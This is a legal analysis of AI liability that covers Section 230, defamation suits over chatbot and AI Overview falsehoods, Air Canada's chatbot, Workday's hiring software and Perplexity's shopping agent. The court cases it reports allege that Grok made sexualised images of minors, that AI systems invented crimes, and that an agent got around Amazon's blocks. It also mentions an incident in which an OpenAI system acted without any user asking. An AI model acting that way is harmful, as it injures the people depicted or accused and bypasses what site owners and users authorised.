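Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question of AI in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, functions listed in Section 230, and that this "is not protected". He then asked the lawyers to assume he was right. Justices often test ideas at hearings, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

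On August 3, 2026, Crowell & Moring still described how Section 230 applies to AI features that transform or summarise content as a question no court had decided. No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot maker's Section 230 defence by early December. OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences to the Raine family's suit, but the coordination of the California cases put that suit on hold. The plaintiffs in the Florida State University shooting case argue that OpenAI is not a "passive repository" of other people's material, according to David Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

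### Why Character Technologies left it out

Character Technologies did not plead Section 230 as a defence against Megan Garcia, although it seems at first to have had a better claim to it than most chatbot companies because its users create many of the Characters. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on Garcia's case, told Nolan that he saw this as "kind of a recognition" that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots. But Furlong was on Garcia's side, and the company may have had other reasons for not using the defence.

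One likely reason is that users write only a few lines describing a Character, and the model writes the Character's messages. Section 230 might well apply to the description, but Garcia was suing over what the Character later told her son. The company would have had to argue that whoever wrote the description had also "provided" months of replies that they never saw.

Section 230 would also have been an awkward defence against her claims about age checks and reporting tools. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as resting on the system's design and operation, not on publishing third-party content. Using Section 230 would have required the company to say who had provided the words, which its free speech defence did not.

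### The Grok image suits

The same problem arises with images. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in a California federal court, alleging that its chatbot, Grok, had turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. Amy Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case could test how far Section 230 reaches.

Four other people have brought a proposed class action in San Jose (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, 2026). According to the plaintiffs, X users tagged Grok under people's photographs with instructions such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok publicly replied with the altered pictures. X opened image generation to all its users in December 2025. The plaintiffs say Grok then produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors before xAI restricted the feature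 on January 8.

X hosts users' posts, including the original photograph and the instruction, and Section 230 would normally cover those. It also runs, through an affiliated company, the system that made the new picture and posted it. xAI can argue that Grok is like photo-editing software because the user chose the victim and asked for the illegal part. The plaintiffs can answer that the illegality lies in the finished image, which did not exist until Grok made it. Their argument seems stronger under *Roommates.com*, but the case is closer than one in which a chatbot invents a conviction, because here the user asked for the harm.

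The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X, so hosting is not at issue in her claim.

The San Jose case is before Judge Pitts, who decided *Forrest*. By early August xAI had asked him to move the case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings.

xAI may also have to reckon with its own words. In its suit against Colorado, it described Grok's output as expressive. A plaintiff could quote that against any claim that Grok's pictures were somebody else's content, and the reasoning in *Anderson* would support her. Avoiding the expressive label might not restore Section 230 either. Crowell & Moring suggested in a follow-up to its earlier advice that features which create new output could lose the protection of both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

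### A defence to liability

Lawyers and judges have long said that Section 230 gives companies "immunity". That word was at issue in *California v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on August 10, 2026. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits claiming that social media harms young people. A trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others continue, and Meta appealed without waiting for a final judgment.

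A party must normally wait until a case ends to appeal, except when a later appeal could not put the ruling right, such as a decision to try an official who is legally immune from trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it similar protection, pointing to a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges thought Congress might have added those words to cover lawsuits that seek a court order instead of money. They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a court can still enforce on appeal after a trial. They admitted having used the word "immunity" "somewhat loosely" in the past, but said that usage did not bind them. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same result in 2016.

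A company that loses its Section 230 argument at the start of a case may have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court reviews the issue. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warned on behalf of EFF that smaller services cannot afford such litigation and will take down users' posts to avoid it. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that getting bad cases dismissed early was the law's whole purpose.

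Their objection is strongest for a small forum that only hosts what people write. It is weaker for a chatbot company, because *Forrest* and *Bouck* made protection depend on how much the company's system contributed, and a judge can hardly settle that without evidence. The ruling will still matter to AI companies, many of which are based in the Ninth Circuit. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports two defence lawyers' view that courts are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 to AI tools at the dismissal stage. After *California v. Meta*, a company that loses at that stage in a federal court in the Ninth Circuit will usually need the trial judge's permission to appeal early. State courts, where the Raines are suing, have their own rules on appeals.

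### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the question by amending the law. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed services' immunity from claims involving their use or provision of generative AI. The bill stalled in the Senate after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

Elizabeth Nolan Brown opposes a blanket exclusion of AI from Section 230, though she accepts that the law should not protect AI companies in most cases. She expects smaller firms would find the legal risk too great and withdraw useful products. Miers would prefer a new kind of immunity for systems whose output reflects both the developer's and the user's choices.

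Another problem with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was that it made protection depend on the technology used rather than on who created the harmful content. A review site whose chatbot accurately quoted a customer's post about Dana Pike could have lost its protection, as could a site whose chatbot made up a conviction for her.

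## False statements about people: whose words are they

Even if Section 230 did not block her claim, Dana Pike, the hypothetical roofer, would have to prove defamation, and the review site could contest each element.

Judge Adams wrote in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that a plaintiff in Delaware must show that a statement about them was defamatory (damaging to their reputation), that it reached a third party who would understand it that way, and that it caused injury. Lawyers call the second requirement publication, even if only one person reads the words. The statement must also assert something as fact, and the plaintiff must prove fault. An ordinary person can usually win by proving negligence, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

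A company that calls its chatbot a drafting tool and warns that it makes mistakes is mainly arguing that the output doesn't meet the requirement of a factual statement, because no sensible reader takes a draft as fact. The warnings also help the company argue that it wasn't at fault, since they are evidence that it took care. A company that describes its system as a summary of the web argues instead that the statement belongs to whoever wrote the underlying pages. In the United States, that argument falls largely under Section 230, but in Germany it falls within the law protecting reputation. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a summary is useful only if people can rely on it, while the drafting-tool argument depends on readers not relying on the output.

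### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes in the United States and describes himself as the country's loudest voice for gun rights. He was also a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had supplied. After further queries, it produced a summary that falsely described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

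Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and that the version he was using had a knowledge cutoff earlier than the lawsuit. Within about 90 minutes he found that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In May 2025 Judge Cason of a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, so her ruling rests on evidence, unlike most rulings on chatbots.

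Cason's first ground was that the output stated no facts. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test under Georgia law is whether readers could have reasonably understood the words as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way, given the warnings, the failed link and his own experience. She also held that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl had not believed it.

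On negligence, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would invent things. Cason replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however hard it had worked to prevent them, which is strict liability, not negligence.

Cason's ruling on actual malice depended on Walters being a public figure. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had called him a nationally known public figure, and she agreed. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this.

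The last ground was harm. Walters admitted in his deposition that he had lost nothing. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, described the suit as so weak that the opinion offered only limited guidance. That seems right about fault, since a plaintiff with his own expert might have done better. The post also warned about measuring OpenAI against industry practice, because a company that large more or less sets the practice.

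The ruling on warnings could affect other cases. Goldman pointed out that if such disclaimers defeat liability, there is no point in bringing this type of case. AEI saw a benefit in giving companies a reason to be open about their products' flaws. But Cason was describing a reader who had seen the warnings repeatedly, knew the product's habits and had the means to check. Most people who look up a local business are not in that position. A newspaper that printed a false accusation probably could not defend itself by pointing to a notice that some of its stories were wrong.

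### The Munich injunction

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. Above the links, Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that began with "Yes".

The overviews described the shop as known for dubious practices. They linked it to firms it had no connection with and claimed that it lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. One added that the publisher often changed its name and web addresses to be harder to trace, and that it withheld digital content people had paid for. That overview also named a subsidiary that publishes under the GeraMond imprint. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and mentioned neither publisher.

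The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle the complaint at that email address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in, but a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

On May 28 the Munich Regional Court I granted the publishers most of the injunction they wanted. Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Germany's highest civil court has held that a search engine has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. The Munich court held that this rule did not cover AI Overviews, which were Google's own content (LG München I, 2026).

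The judges relied partly on the overview's form. It answered the question, sorted the alleged tricks under a heading and advised readers what to do, in words and an order that came from none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the AI and its algorithms. The judges gave more weight to the fact that some of the accusations appeared in none of the linked pages. An American judge applying the material-contribution test under Section 230 might well find that persuasive too.

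They also thought Google could check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it drew on. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the accusations. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considered the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual.

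Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker can still be liable even if a reader could have discovered the error. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read no further. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

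The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German courts can issue an injunction against anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference, whether or not they were careless. Several of the accusations were damaging statements of fact, so Google had to show that they were probably true. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the judges did not accept anonymous reviews as proof.

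The Munich judges gave little weight to Google's free-speech interest. They treated some of the overview's claims as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than facts. But they reasoned that these opinions came from an algorithm, not from anyone's conviction, and that offering the feature was mainly a business activity. In Florida, Judge Conway left open whether AI output counts as speech at all. The Munich judges had an easier task because they were balancing interests and did not have to decide that question.

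The publishers lost on two points. The judges did not think the claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the other statement did not appear in either overview. The publishers had not asked for damages, but each further breach of the injunction could cost Google up to €250,000.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google planned to appeal. No higher-court decision had appeared by early December. The order was preliminary but can be enforced in the meantime.

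### Proving fault when no employee chose the words

American plaintiffs have brought similar complaints about the same feature. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said that Google searches had turned up a claim that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, and that one customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive denied the story.

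Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as much stronger than earlier ones, because the company has evidence of real losses and does not appear to be a public figure. If it is not a public figure, it probably has to prove only negligence. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. No ruling on the defamation claim itself had appeared by early December.

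In Illinois, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over overviews that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murder. One cited Wikipedia, whose article, he alleges, did not say this. Google replied that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the overviews as fact, according to the legal news service Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). In Munich, Google had argued that the overviews were based on other people's pages. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the Illinois suit go ahead in September, so the disclaimers did not end the case at the outset. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene's new complaint, filed on October 14, alleges that the false claims continued until at least late September.

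Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, has the hardest task in proving fault. The parties agree, for now, that he is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. His suit lists 22 false statements that Google's AI allegedly produced between August and October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault and claims that he took part in the January 6 riot and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

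That standard concerns what somebody knew or suspected. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication had that knowledge or suspicion. At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and the editor. Nobody at Google wrote that Starbuck had shot a man, and the law does not recognise the software as having a state of mind that a court could attribute to the company.

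Walters tried to solve this by pointing to the decision to release a product known to make mistakes. Starbuck relies on two other theories. One is that Google deliberately built its AI to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence is that the AI "admitted" this when he asked. Google replied that he could hardly accuse the system of constant falsehood and then rely on its output as evidence. The objection is good, because the supposed confession came from the same process as the invented crimes. Starbuck needs internal documents to support his theory.

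Starbuck's other theory is that Google knew about the problem and did nothing. He complained publicly in December 2023 that an earlier Google chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. An employee who tried to help him later told him she had failed and had resigned. He also sent two letters to Google's legal department, in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. This theory is more promising because it identifies people who could have acted. But Google would not know from a letter about one invented accusation that the system would later invent a different one. Starbuck would have to show that the letters covered the later statements, or that so many falsehoods about one man made it reckless to leave the system alone.

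On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit. Google had cited *Walters*, but she noted that the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence, including which warnings Riehl had received. She had not yet seen what warnings Google's users received. Delaware also does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. She was willing to assume that the legal department might include the people responsible for the AI's output, since it takes a team to run such a system.

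Even the AI's supposed confession survived Google's motion to dismiss, along with its claim that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about Starbuck. At that stage, Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible, a lower bar than in federal court. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss how unusually permissive Delaware's rules are. Google had also assumed, for its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore lets Starbuck look for evidence of malice but does not establish what would be enough.

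### Why Georgia and Munich came out differently

Most of the difference comes from the law and from what the plaintiffs asked for. If Walters had sought an injunction in Munich, OpenAI could not have won by showing that it had been careful or that he had lost no money. Its main remaining defence would have been its warnings. The Munich judges might have given those some weight, because they stressed that the overview's text contained no warnings, but they also rejected the idea that a speaker is excused because readers can check the claim.

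In Georgia, the Munich publishers could probably have shown that the overview stated facts, since it answered "Yes" to a customer asking whether a shop was a scam. But to win damages, they would also have needed evidence of negligence and lost business. Their February complaint would have helped show negligence, because similar text was still appearing eight days later.

The warnings worked in one case and not in the other because the two products were designed differently. Riehl had a long exchange with ChatGPT, which failed to open his link and repeatedly displayed warnings. Google's overview gave a finished answer at the top of a page that people were used to trusting. Riehl's scepticism also mattered, and OpenAI could not count on every user to share it.

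The companies' labels seem to have had the least influence. The Munich judges read the overview's text and compared it with its sources before rejecting Google's description of itself as a search engine. In Georgia, Cason judged OpenAI by the standard of a "reasonable publisher" rather than that of a toolmaker, and OpenAI still won. The suits by Keene and Wolf River may make it easier to separate these influences, because they concern the same Google feature as the Munich case but will be decided under American law.

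## Tool or agent: who is held to have acted

The defamation cases depended on whose words a system had produced. When software turns down a job applicant, explains a refund policy or places an order, a court has to decide whose act it was. Companies tend to answer by calling the software a "tool" or an "agent".

### Two meanings of "agent"

A legal agent agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Suppose a shop's purchasing manager orders 500 coats. The shop has to pay for them even if she chose badly, as long as she had authority to buy coats or the shop had led the supplier to believe she did. If she carelessly injures someone while doing her job, the shop usually has to pay for that too, and the injured person can also sue her.

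An AI agent cannot fill the manager's role because software cannot agree to anything, owns nothing that a court could take, and cannot be sued. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw.

An AI agent's acts have to be attributed to some person or firm, usually the customer or the vendor. The customer, meaning the user or business that put the software to work, is roughly in the position of a principal. If the program is only the customer's instrument, third parties will bring their claims against the customer, and the vendor will mostly be liable for defects or for breaking its promises to the customer. But the vendor is a firm, so it can itself be a legal agent. If a court finds that the vendor acts on the customer's behalf and does more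 than sell a program, third parties may be able to sue the vendor as well.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full fare and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

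Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02.

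Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is his interpretation of the airline's argument, though news accounts often attribute it to Air Canada.

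The argument was weak even if the chatbot was an agent or servant. "Servant" is an old legal word for an employee, and a company is generally liable for what its employees and agents tell customers in the course of their work. If the chatbot had been a legal agent, Air Canada would have been in the same position as the shop with the coats. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, no different from a static page. Air Canada would have been liable under either description, and could have avoided liability only if the chatbot had been an independent person.

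Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* expected a reader to be much more cautious, but that reader had seen repeated warnings, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own refund policy.

The decision does not bind any court, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. An employee represented it, it gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Because the claim was for negligence, evidence of careful testing might have helped the airline. Rivers inferred carelessness from little more than a wrong answer on a site that also gave the right one. His main point, that a business is responsible for the information on its website, is hardly controversial.

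### Workday's screening software

Air Canada was the only obvious defendant in its case, but when an employer buys software to sort job applicants, both the employer and the vendor could be responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells such software, rather than the employers. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he said had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

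Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination laws did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed when she ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024).

Lin started with the laws against discrimination by race, age and disability, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin thought the definition also treats agents as employers, so the ban on discrimination by employers applies to agents too.

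She then had to decide which outside firms count as agents. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a firm can be liable when an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. In *Spirt*, a 1982 case, the Second Circuit applied this rule to the administrator of a retirement plan whose mortality tables led to higher payments for men. Workday relied on a 1993 case in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable. But the judges in that case wanted to protect people with limited resources from liability, and they trusted employers to keep their own supervisors in line. Neither reason applied to Workday, which its customers allegedly did not control closely.

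Deciding which applicants to reject is a traditional part of hiring, so Lin asked whether Workday's customers had handed that job over to Workday. On its website, Workday promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates or moving them forward. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some people and rejected others, rather than just applying employers' criteria. The rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person had made the decision.

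Lin considered it irrelevant that software had done the work. Earlier courts had looked at the job the employer handed over, not at how the other firm did it. She reasoned that if the method mattered, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that paid women less, instead of doing the calculations itself.

At the hearing, she also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the vendor could not be an agent, it appeared that no one would be liable.

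Lin did not think every software company was an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The same goes for an email program that delivers the rejections, whereas Workday's software allegedly did take part in choosing.

A lot of hiring software falls between the spreadsheet and the system Mobley described. A program that scores applicants with a formula the employer wrote is close to the spreadsheet. One that learns from past decisions which applicants to prefer is closer to Workday's system. Most employers will not know which kind they have bought, and Lin's test depends on facts about the software that usually only the vendor can supply.

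At one point Lin wrote of handing work to "an automated agent", but she classified the defendant company, Workday, as an agent. She did not need to decide the legal status of its software.

Judge Lin dismissed several of Mobley's claims. She held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because it does not find candidates for employers. She also held that Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing about a bad effect is not the same as intending it. The surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, but in doing so she did not find that the software disadvantages anyone. Employers remain liable for their own hiring, so her reasoning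 lets applicants sue the software vendor as well as the employer. The EU regulates both through its AI Act, which generally classes hiring systems as high-risk.

### Perplexity's shopping assistant

Workday's software acted for businesses, whereas Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, acts for the person using it. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the Ninth Circuit described the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently", since it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions.

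According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to add the line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist demand.

In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

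On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. According to Cooley, she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. She could draw on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit had compared the company to a man whose friend gives him the key to a safe deposit box. The bank can still throw him out if he walks in carrying a shotgun, despite his friend's permission to use the box.

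Chesney's order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it that month, Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Three judges heard Perplexity's appeal in Seattle and, according to Stockopedia, grappled with how a 1986 law should apply to AI.

On August 4 the judges set the injunction aside. The law firm ZwillGen divides their reasoning into two findings. The first was that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

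The second finding was that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, because everything passed through the user's computer. By contrast, in *Power Ventures* the company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The judges also discussed a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. They accepted that the Assistant did more than the extension, but neither company's servers connected to the website.

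Calling the Assistant a tool ruled out the software as the "whoever" but left two candidates, the user and Perplexity. Perplexity was a candidate because the definition of "whoever" that the judges cited, which comes from the federal firearms laws, includes corporations. The judges still had to decide which of the two had used the tool, and they resolved that question in Perplexity's favour because of the route the messages took.

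The CFAA is also a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges in this case worried that on Amazon's theory, ordinary people might face prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Judge John Hinderaker noted that Congress had not designed the 1986 law for AI agents and warned of unintended consequences. The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

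Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the request on September 10.

### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they were predicting that Amazon's hacking claim would probably fail, on the evidence so far.

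The judges also left room for a different result with a different system. Cooley reads the opinion as allowing that a company might itself be "accessing" a site if it exercised more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the site directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid such direct connections. Two agents doing the same task for the same shopper could therefore get different treatment if one works through a browser on her laptop and the other through a browser on the vendor's machines.

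EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, thinks the ruling is right both legally and technically, since users operate the tool. That is a fair reading of a statute about entering computers, where the question is who entered, but it becomes harder to defend as the user does less. A person who watches the Assistant compare three kettles is meaningfully directing it. Someone who tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked, and then doesn't look at it for a year, has done much less to cause any particular visit to Amazon. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, no user had asked for the act, so the obvious party to answer for it is OpenAI.

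### Who gains and who is newly exposed

The ruling most benefits companies that build agents the way Perplexity did. Websites lose a powerful threat, because the CFAA, the federal hacking law, carries criminal penalties as well as damages. Users gain a shopping assistant that Amazon cannot use that law to remove, but under the ruling they are also the ones who acted.

Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against its customers if they, rather than Perplexity, accessed its site. The risk looks small. Customers may enter their own accounts, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people with permission to access information do not violate the CFAA by accessing it for an improper purpose. A contract claim is more realistic, since every customer has agreed to Amazon's terms, but Amazon would more likely close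 an account than sue its owner.

Vendors can also face contract claims. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of public data from LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray point out.

Amazon has already turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on September 20. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent had breached conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see passwords. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint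 against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In that comparison the vendor is a business between the shopper and the shop, whereas in Perplexity's defence the company supplies something the shopper uses. But in a November 2025 blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, Perplexity compared older software to a wrench, and agentic AI to an assistant or employee whom the user hires. If judges had taken the employee comparison seriously, they might have asked who employs the Assistant, since Perplexity built it and its servers determine what it clicks.

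### Why "agent" hurt Workday and "tool" helped Perplexity

Workday was brought into a lawsuit because of the word "agent", although it said the suit concerned only employers. The word "tool" helped Perplexity get out of a lawsuit about hacking. The two companies' systems are fairly similar. Each receives a task from a customer, works out the steps with a model that the vendor runs, and acts in a way the customer may not have foreseen.

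Lin asked what job the customer had handed over. A Comet user hands over the job of moving around a shop, so under Lin's test Perplexity looks like the user's agent. The Ninth Circuit asked whose machine made contact. Under that test, if Workday had sold a program that ran on each employer's own computers, the employers alone might have been held to have acted, though Lin would probably not have cared where the program ran.

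Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Congress wrote "any agent" into the discrimination laws, so Lin could treat Workday as an agent. The CFAA has no such phrase, and liability under it depends on who accessed the computer. Lin was interpreting laws meant to protect people, which courts read broadly, and she feared that nobody would be liable if Workday was not. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a criminal law, which courts read narrowly, and it feared that too many people would be liable. These opposite concerns probably explain the results better than the words "tool" and "agent" do.

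The rulings are compatible because the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to access under the hacking laws. A plaintiff who says that Perplexity's Assistant ordered the wrong thing or leaked a password could still argue that Perplexity acted on the user's behalf and did so badly.

### Contracts that software makes

Contract law has already settled part of this question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts that electronic agents help to make, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

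The model law's drafters called these programs agents, but explained in their official comments that an electronic agent is a tool of its user, and that the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

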